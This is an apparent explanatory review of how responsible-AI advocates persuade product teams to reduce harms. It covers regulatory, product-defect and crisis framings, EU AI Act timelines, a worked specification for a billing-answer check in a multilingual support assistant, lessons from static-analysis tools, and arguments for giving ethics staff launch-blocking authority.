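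All these figures depend on telling successes from failures, which often requires people to read and label a sample of requests. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 40 in language E, so a measured success rate of 71 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and a sceptical engineer would be right to object. Labelling 200 requests in each language instead takes the same effort and cuts the margin for language E to about 6 points.

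When a company tests hundreds of subgroups, chance alone produces alarming gaps. Suppose it tests 200 groups on 50 requests each, and the true success rate is 93 per cent for every group. The worst group will typically score about 82 per cent and several will score 100, a gap of about 18 points. An advocate should therefore test the worst group again on fresh data before showing the result to anyone.

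### Three frames

A clear number still leaves the team to ask why it should care. The advocates interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues answered with three frames.

The first frame presents the harm as a regulatory problem. Thirteen of the 26 described taking guidance from legal and policy staff and setting priorities by regulatory risk. Seven argued to product teams that ethics work would help the company avoid expensive lawsuits. Some companies had whole teams documenting models to comply with legislation, or correcting unfairness in how advertisements were distributed among users. The frame works because even a team that doubts anyone will suffer can see that a regulator exists and that a penalty or a scandal would be costly.

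The second view presents the harm as a defect in the product. Five participants said they deliberately built a business case to win over product teams, partly to avoid arguments about ethics. Eight went further and sincerely equated ethical AI with accuracy or with a consistent experience for every user. Businesses won't buy a language model that invents facts or produces abuse, so the team can treat both as bugs. One product manager gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in how a platform pays its creators, and called it a "big trustbuster for the customer experience." In the five-language example, suppose each failed request costs $4 for staff to handle. Preventing 80,000 failures would save $320,000 a week, which the product manager can compare with the expected return on a new feature.

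The third presents the harm as a crisis. Nine participants said that ethics teams gained unusual control over a product when bad publicity threatened the company or when the harm was plainly severe. Elections and public unrest had a similar effect. During such a period, one engineer who worked on information reliability built a mitigation that distinguished types of sensitive content, and it led to a broader project on sensitive content. The control was temporary, but some of the changes lasted. An advocate should therefore write a proposal before a crisis, because there will be little time during it.

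The researchers found that the regulatory frame was the most effective of the three at changing what product teams did. One product manager, who did ethics work as a contractor or volunteer, advised advocates to "use legal as the arbitrator," because a single lawyer citing a legal requirement could "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement."

There are several likely reasons. A team ranks a quality defect against every other defect, and can reasonably decide to fix others first. A legal requirement is a condition of selling the product, so it is largely exempt from that ranking. The team also doesn't have to debate whether the harm is wrong. And lawyers often have an influence over launches that advocates lack, so advocates who use this frame are partly borrowing the lawyers' authority. At some companies, products that legal and policy staff marked as high-risk went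 through a stricter release review.

The finding comes from the advocates' own accounts. The researchers interviewed no legal or policy teams and no product teams without an ethics role, and they didn't follow any product to see which argument had changed it. The participants also didn't try different frames on similar teams, as experimenters have done with moral and business language. An advocate may remember the lawyer's intervention because it ended the argument, and forget the months of explanation that came before it. The advocates Duran and colleagues later interviewed also valued policy, though many preferred to invoke it sparingly. None of the three frames covers harms that break no law, damage no product metric and get no press coverage.

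### What regulators can demand in December 2026

Framing a harm as a regulatory problem is only as persuasive as the rule behind it. When Ahlawat conducted the interviews, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. It has since become law, with duties that depend on how risky an AI system is, but the EU has already postponed some of them.

The changes came in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, it moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. With those changes, and as set out in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the main dates are:

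| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI; enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
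| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

On this timetable, an advocate's position is strongest where a ban already applies. Since 2 December, a company that offers an image generator in the EU has needed adequate safeguards against the banned images, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For failing to mark generated output, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. An advocate can now tell a team what fine it risks if it ships without the safeguards.

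Staff at the companies that build the most advanced models can also point to the European Commission, which has been able to enforce legal duties on those companies since August 2026. The duties began in August 2025. Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks.

Someone working on a tool that sorts job applications has a weaker case. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, but the duties for it now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. A product team with quarterly targets can easily decide to deal with that next year. The advocate's best reply is that collecting better data and retesting the model may take most of the remaining time.

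The details of compliance are also unsettled. A high-risk system that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply with the law. But the European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Until the rest are published, a lawyer can tell a team that duties are coming but can say less about exactly what would comply. Deng and colleagues found that companies respond even to rules they only expect, so the Act may still help an advocate before its deadlines, though a deadline that has already moved once is probably less persuasive.

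One amendment makes bias easier to measure. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the new law further allows companies to process special categories of personal data, including ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. Several of the advocates interviewed in 2023 had struggled without such data.

In the United States, an advocate can point to an ongoing investigation. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was examining the two companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed both in October over possible consumer protection violations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than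 50 pages. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

These subpoenas compel companies to hand over evidence. They don't set a standard that a product must meet, so a lawyer can't cite them to block a launch, as they could cite a ban. But the request for marketing materials suggests a useful argument. A company might advertise an assistant that works equally well in five languages when its own tests show 95 per cent in one and 71 per cent in another. The advocate can then warn the team that the advertisement may mislead customers and that an investigator could read both the advertisement and the test results. The team has to correct either the product or the claim, and correcting the claim takes less work.

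The AI Act offers little help with the five-language assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the duty to tell users they are interacting with AI, which the assistant must do in every language. But ordinary customer support isn't among the Act's high-risk areas, so the main duties for high-risk systems wouldn't cover the 24-point gap even after 2027. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might cover it. An advocate who opens with "the AI Act requires this" would be wrong, and a lawyer in the meeting would notice, so the saving on failed requests is the safer argument.

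### Threat or opportunity

Research on issue selling gives some support to the second view, but it conflicts with the advocates' experience of using threats. Susan Ashford, who helped originate the idea of issue selling, later worked with her colleague Detert on practical advice for employees. University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* lists their recommendations, which include learning the audience's goals and presenting the idea as a positive opportunity instead of a response to a threat. The advocates in 2023 found that the threat of legal trouble was their best argument.

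The two findings may apply to different situations. A boss is free to refuse an employee's idea for improvement, and a gloomy pitch gives the boss a reason to refuse. A legal duty is much harder to refuse. If this is right, an advocate should use the threat when a rule clearly applies and a lawyer will confirm it, and otherwise talk about what the team stands to gain. Nobody seems to have tested this on product teams.

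Dutton and Ashford also expected some ways of framing an issue to have drawbacks. According to Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management*, they proposed that an issue gets more attention when it appears to have a high payoff, to matter to the organisation's strategy and to be something top managers can resolve. Calling it top management's responsibility should also raise attention, but may harm the seller's credibility. Bundling it with other issues offers safety in numbers, but the message becomes less succinct and the seller gets less of the credit. They offered these as predictions for others to test.

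The 2001 hospital study came closer to showing which moves succeed, because its 82 accounts included failures. The managers saw good timing as judging when to persist and when to involve others. The accounts also suggest that issue-selling moves depend on knowing the organisation well, which is a problem for a specialist who arrives from a central team a month before launch. MIT Sloan Management Review points out that the study covered a single organisation and relied on managers' memories. They may credit their preparation for a success that happened because the budget had room that year.

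*Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time*, a six-year study of a manufacturer, offers an explanation of why familiar terms work. It argues that sellers succeed when their moves bring to mind ideas that recipients already hold, which prompts them to pay attention and act. Engineers who think in terms of defects, for example, already have a routine in which someone reproduces the fault, assigns it an owner and sets a priority. An advocate can start that routine by calling a 71 per cent success rate a defect, whereas people may agree that it is an injustice without anyone being assigned to fix it.

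### Values levers

The three frames get a team to act by replacing the moral question with another. In *Finding Values Levers*, Shilton instead looked for ways to bring the moral question into engineering work. Values levers are design practices that "open new conversations about social values" and help a team agree on those values as design criteria. Shilton observed and took part in two projects, one to build phone software in a laboratory for tracking people's locations, habits and behaviour, and the other to design a future architecture for the internet.

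Location tracking shows how a lever could work. The engineers have to decide how long to store the data, which looks like a question about disk space but also requires them to consider how long a user would want a record of their movements to exist. If they settle on 30 days, automatic deletion becomes a requirement that someone builds and tests like any other, without anyone having to persuade the team that privacy matters in general.

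Ahlawat and colleagues mention other methods from earlier research, including ethics training and exercises in which a team imagines how someone might attack its product. At some of the companies they studied, responsible AI had become a release review alongside privacy, accessibility and security. Because product teams expected questions in this review, they had to think about possible harms in advance.

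A lever could also help with the five-language assistant. If the launch template asked for the success rate in each language, the team would have to discuss the 71 per cent before an advocate raised it. But people can leave a template's fairness section blank, as Nahar and colleagues saw. The storage question is harder to skip, because the engineers can't finish the software without answering it. The nearest equivalent for the assistant would be a minimum success rate for each language in the automatic tests that every new version has to pass.

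## Third view: hand the team a fix it can ship

Suppose the product manager of the five-language assistant agrees that a 71 per cent success rate in language E is a defect, but the launch is three weeks away. If the advocate asks the team to improve language E, the team can't schedule the work, because nobody can say how long it will take, whether it will succeed or what it might break. Even a product manager who cares may reasonably put it off until next quarter. Supporters of the third view think many concerns stall at this point, and that the advocate should bring a small change that someone has already tested.

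The case for offering a fix the team can ship is strongest near a deadline. An open-ended request leaves the team to do the research and is easy to turn down. A change that needs eight days of work and comes with test results and an off switch is harder to dismiss, because the product manager has to say what is wrong with it.

Ahlawat and colleagues' 2023 interviews give this view some support. Ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over mitigations, because mitigations, unlike measurements, may disrupt someone's plans. One participant said that in the vast majority of cases product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end of development, and so concentrated on mitigations that a team could still apply then and spent less time recommending bigger jobs such as collecting new data. Some product teams devised mitigations without consulting the ethics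 staff, who sometimes had to rebuild them.

Outside evaluators face a similar problem. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for independent experts to assess an AI system. One of its five requirements is that the assessment produce concrete recommendations for improvement. They included this requirement because they found many existing approaches too abstract to put into practice.

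### What an intervention specification contains

An intervention specification is a written description of a mitigation, complete enough for a team to build, test and undo it without further research. It should fit on a page or two. Each part answers an objection a busy team could fairly raise.

| Part | What the advocate writes | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The change | What the product will do differently | We don't know what you want |
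| Where it goes | The component the engineers will alter | We'd have to work out how to build it |
| Trigger | The exact condition that sets it off | It will affect every user |
| Engineering days | An estimate, preferably from an engineer on the team | We don't have time |
| Added delay | How much longer a user will wait | It will make the product slow |
| Test and pass mark | The data, the measurement and the result needed | We can't tell whether it works |
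| Owner | The person who will maintain it | Nobody will look after it |
| Staged rollout | Which share of users gets it, and when | It's too risky to switch on at once |
| Condition for undoing it | The result at which the team turns it off | We'll be stuck with it |
| What it does not fix | The harm that will remain | You'll be back next month with a surprise |
| Smaller version | A reduced change for after launch | We can't do this before launch |

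The advocate and the team should agree on the pass mark before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the advocate may be tempted to call a weak result a success, and a reluctant team can keep asking for a better one.

The condition for undoing the change matters because mitigations can also cause damage. One company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues rushed out a company-wide list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other systems.

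The advocate should say what the change does not fix, even if this seems to weaken the pitch, because otherwise the team may record the whole problem as solved. A team offered a smaller version of the change will often choose it because it takes less work, so an advocate should include one only if it would do some good by itself.

### A specification for the five-language assistant

The figures in this example are invented. Of the 400,000 requests a week in language E, 40,000 concern billing. The assistant fails on 29 per cent of these, or 11,600, and a wrong answer about a bill can cost a customer money. Improving the assistant's command of language E would take months. The advocate instead proposes checking each billing answer before the customer sees it and sending the customer to a person if the answer looks wrong.

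| Billing requests a week | Assistant's answer is wrong | Assistant's answer is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check sends customer to a person | 8,700 | 3,300 | 12,000 |
| Assistant answers as before | 2,900 | 25,100 | 28,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 28,400 | 40,000 |

The check catches three-quarters of the failures (8,700 of 11,600). It also makes 3,300 customers a week wait for a person when the assistant would have answered them correctly. Among customers who still get the assistant's answer, the failure rate drops from 29 per cent to about 10 per cent (2,900 of 28,000).

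The specification might read as follows:

- Change: a second AI model reads the request and the assistant's draft answer, and scores how likely the answer is to be wrong. If the score is too high, the customer goes to a member of the billing staff.
- Where it goes: between the draft and the customer, using the existing code that transfers customers who ask for a person.
- Trigger: the request is in language E, the assistant has labelled it as billing, and the score is above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.
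- Engineering days: eight, with three to connect the second model, two to adapt the transfer and three to test.
- Added delay: half a second for billing requests in language E and none for other requests. Customers who go to a person wait about six minutes.
- Test and pass mark: the team runs the check on 2,000 past billing requests that reviewers have labelled. It passes if it catches at least 70 per cent of the failures and sends no more than 33 per cent of all the requests to a person.
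- Owner: the engineer who maintains the transfer code. The billing support manager is responsible for the staff queue.
- Staged rollout: 5 per cent of billing requests in language E for a week, 25 per cent for another week, then all of them.
- Condition for undoing it: the team turns the check off with a single setting if more than 40 per cent of a day's requests go to staff, or if the average wait passes 15 minutes.
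- What it does not fix: 2,900 billing failures a week remain, along with 104,400 failures in language E on other subjects. The assistant itself gets no better at the language.
- Smaller version: within two weeks of launch, the team adds a link to a person under each billing answer in language E. This takes a day, but helps only customers who notice that an answer is wrong.

The test sample should contain about 580 failures. If the check catches 75 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, which is just enough to show that the true rate is above 70 per cent.

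Writing the specification also reveals a cost that the advocate could easily have missed. In the earlier business case, each failed request cost the company $4 in staff time. Staff will still have to handle the 8,700 failures that the check catches, so catching them doesn't automatically save money, and the 3,300 needless transfers add $13,200 a week. The check pays for itself only if reaching customers before they get a wrong answer saves at least about $1.50 of staff time per caught failure. That is possible, since nobody has to undo a mistaken refund, but the advocate would need to measure it.

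At ten minutes each, the needless transfers also take 550 hours a week, or about 14 full-time staff who know language E. Finding those staff may be harder than the eight days of engineering. If the support manager can't find 14 people, the advocate can raise the score that triggers a transfer, which means fewer needless waits but more wrong answers.

Billing makes up a tenth of requests in language E, so even if the team counts every caught failure as a success, the check raises the language's overall rate only from 71 to about 73 per cent. The advocate should therefore agree with the team in advance to judge the check by billing failures.

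An advocate needs a lot of access to write such a specification. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues could not get a connection to the product that matched what users saw, and had to write scripts to collect its output. Others found that a model's documentation was incomplete or that its original developers had left. One solution is to write the specification with the team. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes a product manager who turned some regular team meetings into joint evaluations, where the whole team looked at the model's errors in each use of the product. At each step of building the model, the product staff set a fairness requirement and the engineers gave specific guidance on implementing it.

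### Making the work smaller

"Effort and ease" is one of the six themes Wang and colleagues drew from their 2023 interviews. Nine of the 16 participants said companies were far more likely to adopt easy measures. One described the job as steering colleagues towards the more ethical path of least resistance. Another said compromise was necessary to avoid being ignored, but found it dispiriting that "you're never going to reach the radical thing that you want to reach."

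Teams commonly resisted delay because, by the time they heard about a problem, they often felt that their product was ready. A participant in finance said that about 80 per cent of the models their company worked on never went into use, so an advocate who joined every project at the start to raise problems earlier would waste most of that time. Another participant used time-boxes, in which a team delayed its launch by a fixed number of weeks and had to show that it was working on the problem. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. But a time-box doesn't require the team to fix the problem, so the product can still harm users after launch.

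One participant used paperwork as both a reward and a threat, offering to cut the compliance forms for teams that could show they were already addressing responsible AI concerns. Seven participants said colleagues regarded responsible AI work as drudgery. Wang and colleagues suggest presenting it as the difficult technical problem it often is, though they doubt companies should have to make fairness entertaining.

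It also helps to choose a mitigation that involves few other people. A participant at a social media company said that methods that change how a model learns are much harder to introduce than methods that adjust its output afterwards, which spread more easily because they don't need many teams to agree. The billing check works on the assistant's output, so nobody has to retrain the assistant.

Ahlawat and colleagues describe several other ways to reduce the work. Ethics staff sometimes added their own measurements to the programs many teams already have for measuring product performance. The added measurements might suit only one product, but they helped the team start sooner. In the five-language example, a team that already scores a sample of answers each night could break the scores down by language.

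Some companies went further and offered mitigations as a shared service. Ethics staff built classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless) and let any team in the company run content through them, so teams didn't have to build or maintain their own. Staff typically tried a tool on one product, showed that it helped, and then packaged it for others. Some chose a small or less visible product for the trial because a failure there would do less damage.

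Ethics staff also spread mitigations over several releases, requiring the essential changes before launch and agreeing on dates for the rest. This lets the team launch on time, but it works only if the team meets the later dates. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams were likely to postpone longer ethics projects repeatedly unless the projects were among the teams' formal goals. An advocate who agrees to leave a fix for a later release should ask the product manager to include it in that quarter's targets and assign it an owner.

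### Piggybacking on an existing review

An advocate can also attach a new requirement to a process that teams already have to complete. Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking in a 2023 study, which has the same lead author as the 2026 research review. They interviewed 17 practitioners and held workshops with 12, six of whom they had also interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and had all worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles.

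One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt them. Its privacy team had a ten-question assessment that every product team had to complete before launching an AI feature. The data scientist made allies in the privacy team and added fairness questions to the assessment, so nobody had to persuade product teams to answer them. People from other teams later got in touch to say they wanted to work on fairness too.

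A product manager in the study did something similar, adding "little things" to the company's privacy practice instead of creating a separate fairness process. Colleagues already accepted that privacy mattered, so the manager didn't have to explain why fairness did. Five participants in the study by Wang and colleagues also attached fairness work to other changes. One made a fairness improvement while the company was moving to new hardware. Another suggested that a team already paying to clean up its data should also check it for fairness.

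Piggybacking saves a team effort but, like the regulatory frame, relies on borrowed authority. The advocate depends on the privacy team's continued goodwill, and the data scientist doubted the arrangement could last. Both the data scientist and the product manager eventually wanted a separate fairness assessment with its own resources.

Privacy and fairness can also conflict. A privacy reviewer may want the company to collect as little data as possible about its users, while a fairness test may require data on their ethnicity or disability. The data scientist wanted the company to examine such trade-offs openly, and adding a few questions to a privacy form is a poor way to do that. A form also can't make a team fix anything. A team asked for the success rate in each language can answer "71 per cent" and move on, so the question would work better with a link to the specification.

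### What happened to warnings about code

Few researchers have counted how often product teams adopt responsible AI mitigations. Software companies have better figures for another kind of unrequested advice, the warnings from static analysis tools, which check a program's code for likely mistakes without running it. Like advocates, the people who build these tools can point out a fault but usually need someone else to fix it.

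In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, specialists at the company describe two ways they used a tool called Infer. At first they ran it every night on all the code of Facebook's Android app, picked 20 to 30 issues from the results, and assigned them to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. Developers acted on almost none. The specialists then had Infer comment on new code during code review, when another engineer reads a proposed change before it joins the company's code. Developers fixed more than 70 per cent of these issues, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. When Facebook released Infer to the public in 2015, it put the recent fix rate at around 80 per cent.

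Facebook's developers gave two explanations. To act on a warning from the nightly list, they had to drop one problem and recall the details of another, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the code. A warning on their own change was also probably relevant to them, while an item on the list might concern code someone else wrote years ago.

This was not a controlled experiment. The specialists assigned only a few dozen issues from the list, and these came from code that was already in the app. Faults in old code may matter less, because users and testers have usually found the worst ones. In a survey that supports this, Google developers judged that 74 per cent of the issues a tool flagged while they were building new code were real problems, compared with 21 per cent of those it found in code the company had already accepted. Newer, more serious faults could therefore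 explain part of Infer's improvement, but probably not the whole rise from near zero to 70 per cent.

Google's attempts show that putting warnings in code review isn't always enough. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failures with a tool called FindBugs, then success with a system called Tricorder.

| Date | How developers received the warnings | What happened |
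|---|---|---|
| 2006 | On a dashboard with nightly results | Few developers looked at it |
| May 2009 | In a company-wide week of fixing | Engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640, or 16 per cent |
| Until 2011 | As comments in code review | Developers lost confidence because too many warnings were unhelpful |
| January 2018 | As Tricorder comments in code review, often with a ready-made fix | Reviewers asked for a fix more than 5,000 times a day |

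In *Tricorder* (2015), Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues describe the changes they made so that developers would use the system "without prompting from a small group of advocates or management." By default, it showed most warnings only on lines the developer had just altered. They counted any warning a developer chose not to act on as a false alarm, even if it was technically correct, and aimed to keep false alarms below 10 per cent. For one check, three-quarters of the complaints came from people who had misunderstood the message, and rewording it or linking to an explanation solved the problem.

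Tricorder also let developers object to its results. Reviewers could press "Please fix" to ask for a repair, and either the reviewer or the code's author could press "Not useful". If a check drew too many objections, the Tricorder team turned it off until the person who wrote it had improved it. In January 2018 there were about 250 objections a day, or one for every 20 requests to fix. These figures don't show what share of the problems developers fixed. Tricorder was already producing some 93,000 results a day in 2015, so many probably drew no response, and developers could also fix a problem without pressing anything.

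The evidence on ready-made fixes comes from Error Prone, a related Google tool. Before banning a type of mistake, the Error Prone team searched all of Google's code for existing examples, wrote a correction for each and sent these to the teams responsible, which eventually approved them all. In a survey of developers who had received a correction, 57 per cent were happy to have it, 41 per cent were neutral and 2 per cent were unhappy. After the cleanup, the Error Prone team changed the rules so that new code containing the mistake would not build.

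### How far the comparison holds

The figures from Facebook and Google don't predict how often a product team will accept a mitigation for an AI harm. A typical Error Prone check looks for a simple slip, such as two items in the wrong order. A developer can see the mistake and correct it in minutes without losing anything. The billing check needs labelled data and 14 more support staff, makes some customers wait and leaves the team to weigh one group's convenience against another's money. No single line of code or developer is responsible for the 71 per cent success rate.

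Developers fixed harder problems less often, even in code. At Facebook, they fixed only about half of the issues reported by a check for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. They still valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down. A low fix rate can therefore mean that the repairs are difficult, not that the team thinks the problem is unimportant.

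The success of these tools also depended on some authority. Google's management typically didn't require engineers to use static analysis, but reviewers usually withheld approval until the code's author had dealt with their comments, including the automatic ones. A developer couldn't ignore an Error Prone check that stopped the code from building. At Facebook, developers or security staff acted on about 80 per cent of the reports from Zoncolan, a separate tool for security faults. But the security engineer on duty could block a change, so that figure is weak evidence that a well-timed suggestion works by itself.

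The comparison is more useful as a guide to method. An advocate should raise a problem while the engineers are working on that part of the product, and attach a small correction they can check themselves. The advocate should also track how many past warnings were useful, because a few bad ones can make colleagues ignore the rest.

The advocate could draw on Google's practice of cleaning up first when introducing the minimum success rate for each language. If the advocate demanded 90 per cent immediately, language E would fail the test and the team couldn't release anything, so it would probably reject the rule. The advocate could instead set the minimum for language E at 70 per cent, just below its present level. The team would meet this minimum without extra work at first, and the rule would stop a later update from making performance in that language much worse. The team could raise the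 minimum after each successful mitigation.

### Tools built into the workflow

Responsible AI tools have spread, but in a 2026 research review, Deng and colleagues find that many still don't suit particular products or the way particular teams build them. They call on researchers to design and test interventions as part of a company's real working process, instead of as separate tools that mainly assess a model's output.

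Many newer tools only help people anticipate harms. Tang and colleagues describe several, including ExploreGen, which suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and BLIP, which collects reports of unwanted consequences from online articles. A team that uses them may find more problems and still not know what to build.

Privy, a tool for people without privacy expertise, also has users propose mitigations. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) built two versions. Both take the user through a product idea's likely uses and the data it needs, then through the privacy risks and possible remedies. One version is a plain document template, and the other includes suggestions from a language model. Twenty-four practitioners each used one version to write an assessment, and 13 independent privacy experts judged the results. The experts rated the work from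 both versions highly, but found the mitigations from the language-model version more effective and better suited to the risks.

This is encouraging for advocates who have to write specifications on subjects they don't know well. But every participant used some version of Privy, so the comparison shows what the language model added, not how people would have done without the tool. The experts also judged written plans, which can be excellent and still omit the engineering days, the owner or anything else a product manager needs to schedule the work.

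Other tools bring testing into the program where developers write code. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov and Gasparian, 2026) describes one from JetBrains, which makes such programs. When a developer runs an AI feature, the toolkit records each step. The developer can add a bad result to a collection of test cases with one click, and later rerun the collection like any other software test. An advocate could use this to turn wrong billing answers in language E into tests that the team sees every day.

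Sokolov and Gasparian report that many developers tried the toolkit when JetBrains promoted it to them as they ran their code, and that those who recorded their runs tended to keep using it. These early figures come from the product's makers and concern the general quality of AI features. The approach also doesn't reach developers who work in a different program. Google's developers used so many different programs that its static analysis teams relied mainly on code review, which everyone had to go through.

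AI tools now review code too. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden? (2026)* describes Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, introduced in February 2025. The tool comments on a proposed change before or alongside the human reviewers, who can then concentrate on larger questions. A company could use a similar tool to flag changes that weaken a mitigation, for example by removing the billing check. It would need the same limits on false alarms as Tricorder, or developers would soon start ignoring its comments.

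An advocate who can't program could also give the specification to an AI coding agent and bring the team a working draft of the billing check. That might save most of the five days set aside for building it. The team would still have to review the code, label 2,000 requests, run the test and find the support staff, and a product manager would still have to agree to make some customers wait.

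## Fourth view: persuasion cannot replace authority

A product manager can read the specification for the billing check, accept every number in it and still launch without the check. The advocate can then only ask again. People who hold the fourth view think this happens so often that better stories, frames and specifications will never be enough. They want someone whose job is to prevent harm to have decision rights, so that a dangerous product cannot launch until that person is satisfied.

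Proponents of this view argue that persuasion makes safety depend on the advocate's skill and the listener's goodwill. Of two equally dangerous products, only one may get a mitigation, because its manager is curious and the other's is busy. Suppose an unusually gifted advocate persuades 80 per cent of teams. Over ten launches, the chance that every team agrees is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, and on average two products ship with the harm in place. If the company adopts a rule that covers all ten launches, the advocate has to win the argument only once.

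Persuasion also moves the risk from the company to the advocate, who has to ask for a delay in person, in front of colleagues whose promotions may depend on the launch. Nobody sees the harm that a delay prevents, but if the product ships and hurts someone, people may ask why the person responsible for ethics didn't prevent it. Holders of the fourth view consider this unfair and dangerous, because people who expect to suffer for speaking up learn to keep quiet.

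### How the argument developed

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at large technology companies who had ethics in their job description or had made it a personal mission. The researchers called them "ethics owners", because in corporate language the owner of a project is responsible for it, though usually not alone. Companies had created these roles under public pressure, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US election.

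The researchers doubted that ethics owners could challenge the industry from inside, because the owners had to work within three of its beliefs. The first is meritocracy, the belief that the industry's talented people are the best judges of any problem. Engineers can use it to dismiss a possible harm as unrealistic, and it makes failures look like individual mistakes. The second is technological solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technical fix, which reduces ethics to a checklist that a team can finish. The third is market fundamentalism, which limits ethics owners to proposals that don't hurt profits. A research leader said that if a process was an obstacle that added no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to."

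*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) described the job as a set of tensions. For example, ethics owners' personal ethics may differ from the company's, and the results of their work often don't fit its metrics. Harms depend on their setting, while the company wants a solution that works everywhere. Ethics owners learned to navigate these tensions, without resolving them, while protecting the company's profits. Moss and Metcalf encouraged them to publish case studies, discuss failures, work with civil society and push for measures of social benefit. These steps would make the job easier but would not give an ethics owner the authority to hold back a product.

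A later interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023), dealt more directly with authority. The researchers held 25 interviews, 21 of them mainly with current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They concluded that companies had "decoupled" their policies from practice. A company under outside pressure adopts principles and hires staff, but leaves the way it builds products largely unchanged. The researchers called these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to close the gap through personal influence.

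Most of the participants' colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help. This is a problem for the first view, because these colleagues didn't need convincing that harm mattered. Participants said they lacked support from leaders, and a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Participants made up for this with diplomacy. Dave (all names are pseudonyms) found out who had the most influence on each team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented results. Ayesha had to message engineers to get anything done, but had to avoid messaging them so often that she annoyed them.

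### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues found three barriers that diplomacy often failed to overcome. The first was that launches came before everything else. Product managers controlled the time and money for a new dataset or a fairness evaluation, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, said no team had opposed her suggestions, but teams might say they had no time before launch. Several participants mentioned a feature that should not use AI at all, and an advocate can't reduce a request to leave out AI to eight days of engineering.

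But Smith and colleagues found that product managers themselves need the organisation's backing to delay a launch, so the authority an advocate lacks may belong to someone more senior than the product manager.

The second barrier was that ethics is hard to quantify. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow some activity down, but had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that strong, partly because the company's data systems did little to help anyone collect it. Without that evidence, the company kept increasing engagement.

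This example shows how authority would shift the burden of proof. An advocate who relies on persuasion has to prove that the product is harmful, so it ships if the evidence is unclear. If a release review can block the product, the team has to show that it is safe enough before it ships. Someone with authority can also settle questions that persuasion leaves open. When one participant recommended fairness tools, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80 or 85 per cent. He often had no clear answer, and the law did not provide one.

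Frequent reorganisations were the third barrier. James's team had three bosses during his three-month internship, and he couldn't find out what earlier colleagues had tried. A reorganisation is especially damaging to an advocate whose influence depends on relationships, because a product manager who has come to trust the advocate may move to another team, while a written rule is more likely to stay in place.

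The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are far too few to support a general claim, but they suggest that some advocates never meet the people they need to persuade.

### Who pays for speaking up

Sam told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it", because the process had no place for such objections. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem near a launch and had to become a whistleblower without protection. He thought companies put this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions.

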